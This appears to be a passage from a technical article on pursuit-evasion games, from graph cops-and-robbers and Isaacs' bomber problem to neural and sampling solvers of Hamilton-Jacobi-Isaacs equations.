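Within a distance μR of the centre, she can swim a full circle around the centre at least as quickly as he can run around the lake, so she can reach the edge of this inner circle with the man directly opposite her, on the far side of the centre. Suppose the lake has a radius of 100 metres, she swims at 1 metre per second and he runs at 4.5. The inner circle then has a radius of 22.2 metres. If she swims straight for the shore from its edge, she needs 77.8 seconds, but he gets there first because he runs half the shoreline in 69.8.

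She does better to leave along a tangent to the inner circle, turning away from the side he is coming from. She swims farther, 97.5 metres, but he has to run half the shoreline plus another 77 degrees of it, which takes 99.7 seconds. If he turns back, he has to pass the point opposite her again, and by then she is nearer the shore than when she set out. Isaacs' backward method leads to the same tangents. The two arrive together when

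√(1 − μ²)/μ = π + arccos μ,

which gives μ ≈ 0.217. The lady escapes if she is faster than this, and the man can prevent it if he is more than about 4.6 times as fast as she is.

The size of the lake does not affect this ratio, but its shape does. In a canal 1 kilometre long and 10 metres wide, a swimmer in the middle is 5 metres from either bank. The runner has to guard both banks, and even from the midpoint of one end he is 505 metres along the shore from each landing point, so a swimmer with a hundredth of his speed can escape.

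### Something to run around

A single building can save the man from the lion, even when the capture radius is large. Suppose the building is a square with sides of 10 metres, and the man stays against the wall, halfway round the perimeter from the point on the wall nearest the lion. Because the building is convex, that nearest point never moves faster than the lion. A man as fast as the lion can therefore stay halfway round forever, at least 10 metres from the lion.

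A second pursuer can come round the building the other way, but two are not always enough. *Escaping a Polygon* (2020) reports that an evader can avoid two equally fast pursuers in one polygonal region with several holes. Capture therefore depends on the number and arrangement of the obstacles as well as on the players' speeds.

### The hamstrung squad car

In the police chase from Isaacs' 1951 paper, the squad car moves two squares at a time on an infinite grid, either straight ahead or to its right, and cannot turn left or reverse. The fugitive moves one square in any of the four directions. In *Hamstrung Squad Car*, a version for pocket calculators (Puetter, 2017), the car wins when it comes within one square of the fugitive, diagonals included. According to Martin Gardner, as quoted in The Magnet, Isaacs found that there are exactly 69 starting squares for the fugitive from which the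 car can force a capture.

The number comes from working backward. As in the chauffeur game, only the fugitive's position relative to the car's position and heading matters. The fugitive is already caught on the car's square or any of the eight around it, a total of 9 squares. One car move catches a fugitive in the three-by-three block centred two squares ahead of the car or the block centred two squares to its right. Counting overlapping squares only once, the total is 21.

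For a capture in two moves, the car's first move must leave the fugitive on a square from which all four of his moves lead into those 21. Only two squares outside the original nine qualify. One is two squares ahead of the car, and the other is two squares to its right. The car can create this position from four new starting squares, so the total rises to 25. Repeating these steps gives 34, 40, 44, 48, 54, 61, 64, 67 and 70 squares, after which another round adds nothing. The 70 include the car's own square, and excluding it gives Isaacs' 69. The longest chase takes 11 car moves.

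The fatal area is lopsided, reaching seven squares ahead of the car and seven to its right, but only two to its left. Of the 70 squares, 51 lie to the right of the car's column and 8 to the left. A fugitive six squares straight ahead escapes by dodging left, although the car is twice as fast.

### Cops and robbers

Cops and robbers is the standard pursuit game on a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Richard Nowakowski and Peter Winkler introduced it in 1983, and Alain Quilliot did so independently. The cops choose their starting vertices, and then the robber chooses one. In each round, every cop moves along an edge or stays put, and then the robber does the same. Both sides see all positions, and the cops win if one of them shares a vertex with the robber. The cop number of a graph is the smallest number of cops that can always win.

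One cop wins exactly on the dismantlable graphs, which are those we can reduce to a single vertex by removing corners one at a time. A vertex u is a corner if some other vertex v is adjacent to u and to all of u's other neighbours. Before the robber's last move, the cop must threaten the robber's vertex and every vertex he could move to, so the robber must be on a corner. A graph without corners is therefore safe for the robber, unless it has only one vertex. Removing a corner doesn't change who wins, because the cop can treat a robber at u as if he were at v.

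A rectangular grid with at least two rows and two columns has no such vertex if the players move only up, down, left and right, so one cop always loses. If diagonal moves are also allowed, each outer row folds onto the next, so the grid is dismantlable and one cop wins. Blocking one interior square lets the robber evade a single cop again. The grid then dismantles only down to the four squares that share a side with the blocked one. These form a loop, and the robber can stay on the opposite side of it from the cop.

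### Solving a small graph by hand

Let A, B, C and D be the corners of a square, joined in that order, with a fifth vertex E joined only to A. One cop chases one robber. A state consists of both positions and whose turn it is, so there are 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 states.

Backward induction starts by marking every state in which the cop has caught the robber. On the cop's turn, we mark a state if at least one move leads to a marked state. On the robber's turn, we mark a state only if every move, including staying put, leads to a marked state.

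| Round | Newly marked, cop to move | Newly marked, robber to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both on the same vertex (5 states) | Both on the same vertex (5 states) |
| 1 | Cop next to the robber (10 states) | Cop at A, robber at E |
| 2 | Cop at B or D, robber at E | Cop at B or D, robber at E |
| 3 | Cop at C, robber at E | None |

The marking then stops. The round number is also the number of cop moves needed, so the table solves both the game of kind and the game of degree. With the cop at C and the robber at E, whoever moves first wins. A cop who moves first traps the robber in the dead end in three moves, but a robber who moves first runs to A and can then stay on the opposite side of the square from the cop.

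Some states remain unmarked for every position of the cop, so the robber can always choose a safe start, and one cop is not enough. Two cops can guarantee capture by starting at A and B, where together they threaten every vertex.

A suitable set of safe states proves that the robber escapes, without solving the whole game. *The cop number of the flower snarks, and the generalized Petersen graphs* (2026) gives three conditions for such a set: it must offer the robber a start for every placement of the cops, no cop may be on or next to the robber when the cops are about to move, and after any cop move the robber must have a reply that stays in the set. The paper uses these conditions to prove a theorem of Martin Aigner and Michael Fromme, that at least three cops are needed if every vertex has three or more neighbours and the graph has no loop of three or four edges. In such a graph, a cop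 who is not on the robber's vertex can threaten only one of the robber's neighbours, since threatening two would complete a short loop. Two cops therefore leave the robber at least one safe move.

### How many cops a graph can need

The same argument shows that more neighbours require more cops. The points and lines of a projective plane of order 9 form a graph with 182 vertices. Each vertex has 10 neighbours and no loop is shorter than six edges, so the graph needs at least 10 cops. Larger graphs of this type need a number of cops proportional to √n, where n is the number of vertices. Henri Meyniel conjectured that no connected graph needs more than a constant times √n cops.

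For about 40 years, the best general bounds were only slightly better than n. In November 2026, *A proof of the weak Meyniel Conjecture* (Erde, 2026) showed that a constant times n^(3/4) ln n cops are always enough. Erde developed the initial proof strategy with ChatGPT. Jesse Geneson independently obtained essentially the same bound by similar methods. Meyniel's conjectured bound of order √n remains open for graphs in general.

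Erde's proof starts with a list of every walk the robber could take in a fixed number of rounds. For any set of these walks, a single cop has a strategy that intercepts at least about 1/√n of them. The cop predicts where the robber will be at some later time, gets there early, and then retraces the robber's likely path backward to meet him, updating the prediction after each move. A second strategy intercepts the same share of the remaining walks, and the proof keeps adding strategies until no walks remain. The cops follow these strategies at the same time, one cop per strategy, so one of them intercepts the robber whichever walk he takes.

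Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about D√n cops, where D is the largest distance between two vertices. That gives Meyniel's bound, up to such factors, for graphs in which D is very small. For other graphs, extra cops first guard long shortest paths, one per path, until D is at most about n^(1/4) in the region left to the robber. About n^(3/4) guards are enough, and the walk-by-walk strategies need about as many more cops.

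### Choosing at the same moment

All these graph games alternate turns, so the player to move knows where the opponent is and both players can use fixed rules. With simultaneous moves, a fixed rule may not be enough. For example, suppose a cop and a robber are at opposite ends of a single edge and simultaneously choose whether to stay or cross. If they choose differently, they end on the same vertex and the cop wins; otherwise the game continues.

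If the cop follows a deterministic rule that the robber knows, the robber can copy its choice every time and never be caught. The cop should therefore toss a coin, which gives an even chance of capture in each round whatever the robber does. If the robber also tosses a coin, the cop cannot improve on those odds, so the value of the game is an expected capture time of 2 rounds. The robber has zero probability of escaping forever, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees capture. If the players alternate turns instead, the cop wins on its first move.

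The outcome also depends on whether passing each other on the edge counts as capture. If it does, the cop wins in one round by crossing and does not need to randomise.

### How the number of states grows

Backward induction works on any finite graph, but every extra cop multiplies the size of the table. For k interchangeable cops and one robber on n vertices, *The Game of Cops and Eternal Robbers* (2020) counts n times C(n + k − 1, k) configurations, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a fixed number of cops, this grows like n^(k+1). On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, it comes to:

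| Cops | Configurations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 505,000 |
| 3 | 17,170,000 |
| 5 | about 9.2 billion |

Recording whose turn it is doubles these figures. Researchers are still working on faster ways to decide whether k cops can win. *Reproducing the k-copwin Algorithm* (Mann, Muise and Meger, 2026) reproduces one that Petr, Portier and Versteegen proposed in 2022.

No algorithm can avoid this growth entirely. When the number of cops is part of the input, deciding whether they can win is EXPTIME-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, which provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP. Arthur Goldstein and Edward Reingold proved this in 1995 for directed graphs, whose edges can be one-way, and for games with given starting positions. They conjectured it for the standard game, where the graph is undirected and the players choose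 where to start. Kinnersley proved the conjecture in *Cops and Robbers is EXPTIME-complete* (2013), and *Bounds on the length of a game of Cops and Robbers* (2017) gave a shorter proof.

Moving to continuous space does not remove this difficulty in general. *Escaping a Polygon* cites a proof that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether an evader moving among polyhedral obstacles in three dimensions can reach a goal before a single pursuer catches it.

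## Pursuit when information is hidden or late

In most of the games so far, both players can see where everyone is. If they learn positions late or not at all, Isaacs' equation no longer determines how to play, and good strategies usually need some randomness.

The equation gives each player a control for every state, but a player who does not know the state cannot tell which control to use. In the chase along a line, the pursuer should run toward the evader, but in the dark it does not know which direction that is.

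The derivation of the equation also fails. The tenet of transition treats the rest of play as a new game from the current state, which works only if both players know that state. Otherwise, a player's best move depends on everything it has observed so far and on what the opponent may have observed. One possible remedy is to replace the unknown state with a probability for each possible state. A lone decision-maker can update these probabilities by the standard rules, but in a game they depend on the opponent's strategy, which is part of what the solver is trying to find.

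A hidden player who follows a fixed plan stays hidden only until the opponent learns the plan. Both sides therefore have to randomise, as the cop and the robber did when they moved simultaneously. The value of the game is then an average, such as the expected capture time or the probability of a hit.

### The battleship and the bomber

In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion* (1955), Isaacs studied a marksman who learns a moving target's position only after a delay. In his main example, a bomber with a single bomb attacks a battleship that travels at a fixed speed v. A time T passes between the bomber's last sighting and the explosion, so by then the ship may be anywhere in a disc of radius vT.

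To be hardest to hit at one particular moment, the ship would have to be equally likely to be anywhere in the disc. But only a straight path reaches the rim, while many paths lead to each point inside, so the ship would have to sail straight very often. A bomber that waited for such a run could extrapolate it and be certain of a hit, so the ship has to accept some risk now to avoid a larger one later.

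Isaacs simplified the problem by putting the ship on a long row of points. The ship moves one point left or right in each unit of time, and the bomber knows all but the ship's latest moves. If only the latest move is hidden, the ship chooses left or right with equal probability each time, the bomber guesses, and the probability of a hit is 1/2.

Isaacs called the case of two hidden moves "an incubus". Ferguson uses an equivalent version in *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag*, in which a bomber attacks a ship with a bomb that takes two moves to fall. With one hidden move, both players have the same information after every round, so the game can start afresh, but with two, the ship always knows something the bomber does not.

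After two hidden moves, the ship can be two points ahead in the direction of its last observed move, two points behind, or back where the bomber last saw it. It can make these three positions equally likely at a single moment by tossing a coin for the first move and then continuing in the same direction with probability 2/3. A bomber who had to strike at a moment known in advance would therefore hit with probability 1/3.

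The ship cannot stay evenly spread as it keeps moving. To be evenly spread one move later, a ship that has gone left and then right must always go right again. A bomber who sees that turn therefore knows the next move, which leaves only two possible places, and the bomber can hit with probability at least 1/2.

The ship's best strategy is to turn with the same probability x at every move and otherwise keep going. The probabilities of the three places are then:

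- two points ahead: (1 − x)²
- where the bomber last saw it: x
- two points behind: x(1 − x)

The middle probability is x because the ship returns to that point whenever its second move reverses its first. The bomber will aim at the most likely place, so the ship should make the largest of the three probabilities as small as possible. This happens when x = (1 − x)², which gives x = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The third place has a probability of about 0.236. The bomber's chance of a hit is at most 0.382, whenever it strikes.

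This is the value of the game, and Isaacs reports that the ship's optimal strategy is unique, apart from some freedom on its first move. He credits L. E. Dubins with the first solution. The ship must randomise, because if it always made the likelier choice, it would sail straight on forever and the bomber would never miss.

The bomber can guarantee a probability of a hit as close to 0.382 as it likes, but not 0.382 itself. When it strikes, it can aim at the point two ahead with probability 1/√5, about 0.447, and otherwise at the point where it last saw the ship. If the ship can predict when the strike will come, it can hold the probability of a hit to 1/3, so the bomber has to randomize the timing of its one strike over many moves, with only a small chance of striking on each. Making that chance smaller brings the probability of a hit closer to 0.382, but in the limit the bomber never drops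 the bomb. Isaacs called this limit the "ideal" strategy because the near-optimal strategies that use this mix of aim points all lie close to it. To get within any chosen distance of 0.382, the bomber needs only a finite number of moves.

For three hidden moves, later researchers found close approximations to the value rather than an exact solution.

### The princess and the monster

In the last chapter of his 1965 book, Isaacs described a game in which a monster searches a completely dark room for a princess. The payoff is the time until the distance between them falls to the capture radius l. Both players know the shape of the room. The monster has a known top speed w, and the princess may move as she likes.

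Shmuel Gal solved the game in 1979 for small capture radii, and he describes the solution in a chapter of *Search Theory* (Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues, 2013). If the room has area A and the monster has capture radius l and speed w, the expected capture time is about A/(2lw). The monster searches a strip of width 2l as it walks, so it covers at most 2lw of area per unit of time. In a hall 100 metres square, a monster with a capture radius of 1 metre and a speed of 2 metres per second searches at most 4 square metres per second, and the expected capture time is about 2,500 seconds.

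If the princess stood still, the monster would find her in half the time on average. It could walk a closed tour that passes within a metre of every point in the hall, choosing the direction by coin toss. The tour takes about 2,500 seconds, and on average the monster would find her halfway through. A princess who moves can slip into an area the monster has already searched, so its earlier searching no longer narrows down where she is.

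The princess goes to a random point, waits there, and then goes to another random point chosen independently of the first. She is more likely to run into the monster if she moves too often, but if she waits too long, the monster gains by skipping the places it has just searched. The monster divides the room into many narrow rectangles, picks one at random, searches it for a while in a randomised pattern, and then picks another.

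Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, credits the result for convex rooms to both Gal and a 1979 paper by Fitzgerald. They proved that 2l times the value, with the monster's speed set to 1, approaches the area of the room as the capture radius l shrinks to zero. The formula is therefore approximate for any nonzero capture radius, and it becomes less accurate as the radius grows relative to the room. Gal's proof also covers some rooms that are not convex. In search games of this kind, the searcher always has an optimal randomised strategy, but the hider may have only near-optimal ones, the reverse of the bomber problem.

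If the princess sometimes learns where the monster is, she can avoid the rectangle it is searching, so the monster's strategy works less well. Lalley and Robbins found a strategy that works even when she has this information. The monster walks in a straight line until it reaches a wall, then sets off in a new random direction. According to Alpern and colleagues, this strategy fails in rooms that are not convex, where Gal's still works.

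The game is not always easier to solve in a simpler space. On a circular track, the monster should toss a coin after every half lap to choose its next direction. On a straight corridor from −1 to 1, with both players moving at speed 1, the obvious plan for the monster is to start at a random end and run to the other. The princess's best reply is to start near a random end and run to the opposite one. Half the time they start at opposite ends and meet in the middle after 1 unit of time. Otherwise she runs just ahead of the monster, which catches her at the far wall after 2 units, so the average capture time is 1.5.

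Researchers had assumed this was the value, but Steve Alpern and three co-authors showed in *The “Princess and Monster” game on an interval* (2008) that the monster can do better. Hohzaki reports that they bounded the value between 15/11 and 13/9, or about 1.36 and 1.44.

### Hiding one's top speed

A player can also see every position and still lack other information about the opponent. In the version of the homicidal chauffeur game that Mahapatra and colleagues studied, the driver does not know the pedestrian's top speed and assumes it is the highest speed seen so far. The pedestrian has two speeds, knows how the driver makes this estimate, and may switch once from the slower speed to the faster.

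Starting slowly provably does not help the pedestrian from positions where the car's best plan, whichever speed is the true maximum, is to turn straight toward the pedestrian. The car's opening turn, toward the pedestrian's starting point, is the same for both speeds, so the driver's mistaken estimate does not affect that turn and the pedestrian only loses ground by moving slowly.

In the earlier example, the pedestrian starts 50 metres to the car's right and 10 metres ahead. A pedestrian who runs at 5 metres per second throughout is caught after 10.7 seconds, while one who runs at 3 metres per second until the car has finished turning, and at 5 after that, is caught after 10.1 seconds, 0.6 seconds sooner.

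The pedestrian can benefit from starting slowly at positions between the barriers for the two speeds. From there, the car should turn toward a slow pedestrian at once, but it should first drive away from a fast one to make room for the turn. The pedestrian moves slowly so that the car turns toward it, then speeds up on reaching the barrier for the faster speed. The car then has to swerve away to make room, and it has wasted the time it spent turning toward the pedestrian.

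Mahapatra and colleagues computed one such case, with pedestrian speeds of 0.2 and 0.3 times the car's and a capture radius of half the car's turning radius. The pedestrian started just over two turning radii to the car's right and slightly behind it. Capture took 17 seconds when the driver knew the pedestrian's top speed and 20 seconds when the pedestrian hid it. This shows that deception can work from some positions between the barriers, but they have not yet mapped which ones.

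Assuming the worst does not help the driver either, because a driver who expects a very fast pedestrian may swerve away from a slow one he could have caught directly. The 3-second gain also depends on the driver's simple way of estimating speed. A driver who suspected a trick could weigh both possibilities and might lose less time.

### Asking for the evader's position

A pursuer may be able to get the missing information by taking a risk. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a single pursuer chases an evader it cannot see across a bounded map. At any step the pursuer can ask its control unit for the evader's position, but this reveals its own position and the evader shoots. At a distance r, the shot succeeds with probability 2^(−r/s), where s is the shooting radius, so the probability is 1/2 at distance s and 1/4 at 2s.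 The evader escapes if it survives until a time limit.

Both players learned by trial and error over 20,000 practice games. The pursuer had separate learned components for steering, for deciding when to ask, and for predicting the evader's position between answers. La Gatta and colleagues then tested it on 500 new games and compared it with pursuers that asked on a fixed schedule:

| When the pursuer asked | Caught the evader | Was shot | Ran out of time |
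|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.4% | 0% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% |
| Every 20 steps | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| When its learned policy chose to | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

Communication raised the capture rate from 18.4 to 62 per cent, but the evader shot the pursuer in about a third of the games. A pursuer that asked every 5 steps caught the evader no more often than one that never asked. The learned policy did only slightly better than the best fixed schedule. Huang and Zhu had earlier proved that asking at regular intervals is optimal in a simpler game where the pursuer could not be shot.

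Three other learning methods produced more cautious pursuers. The best of these caught the evader in 39.6 per cent of games and was shot in 4.2 per cent. Compared with it, the bolder pursuer makes about 22 more captures per 100 games but suffers about 31 more losses. On these outcomes alone, the bolder pursuer is the better choice only if the harm of losing a pursuer is less than about 0.73 times the value of a capture.

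Memory mattered more than the choice between the best schedules. The pursuer won 11.2 per cent of games when neither player's policy had a memory of past observations, and 88.8 per cent when only the pursuer's did. Giving the pursuer a component that predicted the evader's position also reduced its need to ask questions. Against an evader without such a component, the pursuer's win rate rose from 47.2 to 62 per cent, and the share of steps on which it asked fell from 24 to 15 per cent.

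All these rates hold only against the learned evaders, so they are not capture guarantees.

### What an environment designer has to specify

How far the players can see determines which theory applies. If they can see across the whole arena, the conditions for capture in the earlier sections hold. If they can see no farther than the capture radius, the game is the princess and the monster. At ranges in between, the pursuer has to find the evader before chasing it, and may lose it again. The designer also has to decide whether obstacles block the view and whether a player always notices an opponent within range.

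A limited field of view can add variables to the state. If the pedestrian in the chauffeur game could see only forward, for instance, their heading would become part of the state, because it would determine what they know. Turning to look at the chauffeur might conflict with running away. The players' views can also differ, so that one sees the other without being seen.

A designer who includes a delay should state its length in moves and which observations it affects. Even one extra move of delay matters, as it did for the battleship. A player may know its own current position but have only old information about its opponent.

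Memory determines which strategies a policy can carry out. The battleship has to remember its last move to continue or reverse it, so a policy that receives only the ship's current position cannot play the optimal mixture. Adding the last move to the observation would be enough. The princess needs to know how long she has been waiting. Policies in such games also need to randomise during testing instead of always taking the most probable action.

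The communication rules should specify who receives a message, how late it arrives, any penalty for sending it, and whether the opponent can overhear it. Pursuers who share everything they see, instantly and without penalty, can act as a single player controlling them all. If messages are limited, each pursuer must also account for what its teammates do not know. The designer should also state whether players know one another's top speeds.

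## Computing and learning solutions in many dimensions

Only a few pursuit games have explicit solutions like the Apollonius circle or Merz's barrier for two identical cars. For other games, researchers have to approximate the value numerically. A grid works well for up to about five state variables. Beyond that, researchers mostly train neural networks, whose error is much harder to estimate.

### Working backward on a grid

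Take the chase with a deadline again. Let g(x) be the distance minus the capture radius, whose smallest value is the payoff, and let V(x, τ) be the value of the game when time τ is left. A grid solver places points at regular intervals along each axis of the state space, stores one number at each point, and works backward from the deadline:

1. With no time left, it sets V equal to g at every point.
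2. At each point, it estimates the slope of V from the neighbouring points. The slope gives both players' best controls, and these give the value one short time step earlier.
3. It stores this new value, or g if g is smaller, because the present distance also counts toward the minimum.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has covered the whole period before the deadline.

For the runners at 10 and 8 metres per second, the stored value at a gap of 21 metres starts at 20. Each 0.1-second step lowers it by 0.2, so it reaches zero after 100 steps, which means the pursuer can only just force capture within 10 seconds. At a corner in V, the slopes on the two sides differ, and the solver must combine them so that it approaches the viscosity solution rather than a false one.

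The difficulty is the number of points. With 100 points per axis, 8 bytes per number and a computer that updates a billion points per second, the costs are:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory | Time for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^6 | 8 megabytes | 0.001 seconds |
| 6 | 10^12 | 8 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10^20 | 800 million terabytes | about 3,200 years |

This growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) put the practical limit at five dimensions and report that attempts at seven used very coarse grids and quickly accumulated errors.

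Relative coordinates sometimes reduce the number of dimensions, as they did for the two cars, where six coordinates became three. This reduction does not work when the arena has walls, because the outcome then also depends on where the players are in the arena.

### The same equation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses Shapley's recursion for Markov games. If each step of the chase lasts a time h, the recursion is the minimax Bellman update

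V(x, τ + h) = min{ g(x), max over v, min over u of V(x + h f(x, u, v), τ) },

where u is the pursuer's control, v the evader's and f the velocity of the state. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for the same game is

max{ V − g, ∂V/∂τ − H } = 0, with H = max over v, min over u of [∇V · f(x, u, v)].

To derive the equation from the update, approximate the value at the next state for small h:

V(x + h f, τ) ≈ V(x, τ + h) + h[∇V · f − ∂V/∂τ].

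Put this into the update and subtract V from both sides, which leaves

0 = min{ g − V, h(H − ∂V/∂τ) }.

Dividing the second term by h does not change its sign, and reversing both signs gives the equation. Either the present distance is the smallest the pursuer can force, so V = g, or V changes at the rate H as the time left grows. Isaacs' main equation follows from the tenet of transition in the same way.

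If the players in a Markov game need to randomise, the update uses the value of a matrix game with one row per pursuer action and one column per evader action. For a small time step h, the matrix entries differ mainly through the term h∇V · f. Under Isaacs' condition, this term has a saddle point in pure strategies, so where V is smooth, the advantage of randomising shrinks faster than h.

A grid solver applies the update to every state and needs the equations of motion, whereas a reinforcement learner needs only a simulator. The learner tries a pair of actions, observes the next state, and moves its estimate a little toward the right-hand side of the update. Ding (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the usual goal with one agent is to maximize expected reward, while with several agents the goal may be an equilibrium.

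### Two experiments from the 1990s

Michael Littman introduced minimax-Q in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). The learner stores a number Q(x, u, v) for each state and pair of actions. After every move, it solves the small table game at the next state by linear programming and uses the result to update Q. Littman tested it on a simple soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. He trained one player with minimax-Q and another with ordinary Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of the environment. Each trained against a copy of itself. Against challengers trained to beat each one, the minimax-Q player won more than a third of its games and the Q-learning player won none.

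At about the same time, Mance Harmon, Leemon Baird and Harry Klopf trained a learner on a differential game between a missile and an aircraft. The game had linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so they could calculate the exact solution and compare the learner's solution with it. They found that Q-learning failed to converge as the time step became small.

Short steps are a problem because, as the derivation above shows, the choice of action affects the value only through a term proportional to h. In the chase along a line, a pursuer who stands still for a ten-thousandth of a second delays capture by 0.0005 seconds. If capture takes 10 seconds, an error of one part in ten thousand in the learned values is enough to hide this loss. Harmon and colleagues used advantage updating, which learns the loss divided by the length of the step. For the pursuer who stands still, that ratio is 5 however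 short the step is. The method converged to the known solution at every step length they tried.

Quadratic costs also give a short formula for the best controls in terms of the gradient of the value function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use such a formula in *Reinforcement learning in pursuit-evasion differential game* to learn a pursuer's strategy during the chase.

### DeepReach: fitting a network to the equation

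DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Bansal and Tomlin train it without any examples of correct values, except at the deadline:

1. They first train the network to return g when no time is left.
2. They then draw 65,000 random states, compute the network's slopes at each, and put them into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Training adjusts the network to bring the result closer to zero.
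3. They start with times close to the deadline and gradually include earlier ones, so that correct values spread backward as they do on a grid.

A constant value can also satisfy the equation, so DeepReach penalises errors at the deadline as well. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a later version in which the value is g plus the product of the time left and the network's output, which makes it exactly right at the deadline.

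The network's units apply a sine function because the method depends on accurate slopes. The more common ReLU units produce a function made of linear pieces, so its slope jumps from one piece to the next. When Bansal and Tomlin tried ReLU and two other types of unit, the mean squared error was about ten times as large.

DeepReach was tested against the nearly analytical solution for two identical cars, with a capture radius equal to the turning radius. After about 16 hours of training, its mean squared error was 0.00019, and it put 0.43 per cent of the volume on the wrong side of the barrier. On the same game in all six coordinates, it trained for 17 hours and had an error of 0.00021. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the computation needed for training depends mainly on how complicated the value function is, rather than on the number of state variables. The six-coordinate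 game is a favourable case, though, since its solution still depends on only three numbers.

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) also found that the published network was less accurate when the two vehicles faced each other, which the averages do not show.

Bansal and Tomlin also trained a network on a nine-dimensional game in which one pursuer chases two evaders who must avoid each other. The network found positions from which the pursuer can drive the evaders into each other, although either could escape if chased alone. Bansal and Tomlin had no exact solution to compare with. Two simulated chases, one from each side of the learned barrier, ended as predicted, but all three vehicles used the learned controls, so this test could not reveal a better strategy that the network had missed.

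### ISAACS: training against a learned adversary

ISAACS, short for Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety, is a reinforcement learning method that Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac published in 2023. It trains a controller, which tries to keep a system safe, and an adversary, which tries to make it fail. In a chase, these are the evader and the pursuer. A third network, the critic, estimates the value of the game. Training repeats four steps:

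1. The controller and the adversary play in a simulator, with some randomness so that they try new actions.
2. The critic learns from the recorded moves by the minimax Bellman update, but uses the two players' current actions instead of searching for the true maximum and minimum.
3. The controller changes its policy to raise the critic's estimate.
4. The adversary changes its policy to lower it.

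The method needs no equations of motion. Its weak point is the second step, because the critic can be correct only if both players are close to optimal. If the adversary is weak, the critic will rate dangerous states as safe. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) adds that the critic and both players learn at the same time, so each one's targets keep changing and errors can build up over a long game.

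### Why self-play can cycle

In naive self-play, each player trains against the other's current policy. This can fail in the game of a cop and a robber on a single edge, where the cop wins if one stays and the other crosses. If the robber always stays, the cop learns to cross. The robber then learns to cross too, so the cop learns to stay, the robber learns to stay, and the cycle repeats. The players never learn the equilibrium, in which each stays or crosses with equal probability.

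Cycling can also happen when the equilibrium needs no randomness. Suppose the payoff is u times v, the pursuer chooses u to make it small and the evader chooses v to make it large. The equilibrium is u = v = 0. If both players repeatedly take a small step in the direction that improves their own result, with a step size of 0.1, the updates are

u ← u − 0.1v and v ← v + 0.1u.

Each round multiplies u² + v² by 1.01. The players spiral away from the equilibrium, doubling their distance from it about every 140 rounds until they reach the limits of their controls.

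One remedy is to train against a mixture of all the opponent's past policies. In the cop-and-robber example, the mixture approaches the coin toss. Julia Robinson proved at RAND in 1951 that this works for any finite two-player zero-sum game in table form. Minimax-Q avoids the problem by solving the table game at each state instead of following the opponent's latest move.

### Newer solvers and how their authors checked them

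MADR (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated play to DeepReach. From a random state, the program tries many control sequences for one player while the opponent follows the slope of the current learned value. The best result becomes a training example, and the program repeats the process with the roles reversed. A single value function supplies both players' policies.

Teoh and colleagues compared MADR with a grid solution of a six-dimensional game between two cars. In the grid solution, the evader could not guarantee escape from 7.51 per cent of the states in the region they measured. MADR's estimate was 7.82 per cent, DeepReach's was 4.60 and ISAACS's was 0.37. The paper also reports overlap with the grid solution, where 1 is a perfect match, as 0.997 for MADR, 0.969 for DeepReach and 0.928 for ISAACS. These scores are consistent with overlap of the safe set, which covers more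 than nine tenths of the region, so a method can score highly while missing most of the unsafe states. The percentages of unsafe states imply that overlap of the unsafe set is at most 0.96 for MADR, 0.61 for DeepReach and 0.05 for ISAACS, which missed at least 95 per cent of the unsafe states.

They also played the policies against the grid solution's pursuer, from 100 starting states that the grid solution classed as barely safe. This pursuer caught the MADR evader in 17 per cent of games, the ISAACS evader in 60 per cent and the DeepReach evader in 71 per cent. It also caught the grid solution's own evader in 10 per cent, so the grid solution was not exact near the barrier either.

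In a 20-dimensional game between two drones, MADR was compared only with other methods. Each pursuer caught the MADR evader in at most 7 per cent of 100 one-second games, while an evader using a planner that searches by simulation was caught in 21 to 29 per cent.

HJ-Gauss, the sampling solver of Molu and colleagues, adds a little smoothing to the equation, then changes variables to turn it approximately into the heat equation. The solution at any state is then an average over random points scattered around that state, which avoids storing a grid or a network. The change of variables depends on the solution's unknown slope, so the solver starts with a guess for the slope, computes the average, and repeats with the improved slope.

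HJ-Gauss's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. It used 7.2 megabytes and took about 13 seconds for a 45-dimensional game with 14 pursuers and one evader. In three dimensions a grid is still much better, and took 1.3 seconds to find a barrier that took HJ-Gauss 129 seconds.

Molu and colleagues compared the three-dimensional results with a grid solution, but no comparable solution exists for 45 dimensions. There they measured only the change in the answer between the last two rounds, which was at most 0.06 per cent. The calculation had settled, but they prove that it does not in general settle on the true solution. In three dimensions, the average of 30 runs, taken to remove sampling noise, still differed from the grid solution. The 45-dimensional test also included few close encounters, because they drew positions at random from a square 200 feet wide and the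 capture radius was 1.5 feet. Only about one state in 400 had a pursuer within that radius of the evader.

Feng and colleagues' solver, from September 2026, chooses controls without using slopes or adversarial training. For each control, it simulates one step at the highest setting and one at the lowest, compares the learned values of the resulting states, and picks the setting that is better for the player using that control. The policy network learns to imitate these choices. Training moves backward from the deadline in short time windows, with a separate network for each. In a traffic problem with two vehicles, using a single network instead cut the success rate from 99.7 to 9.3 per cent.

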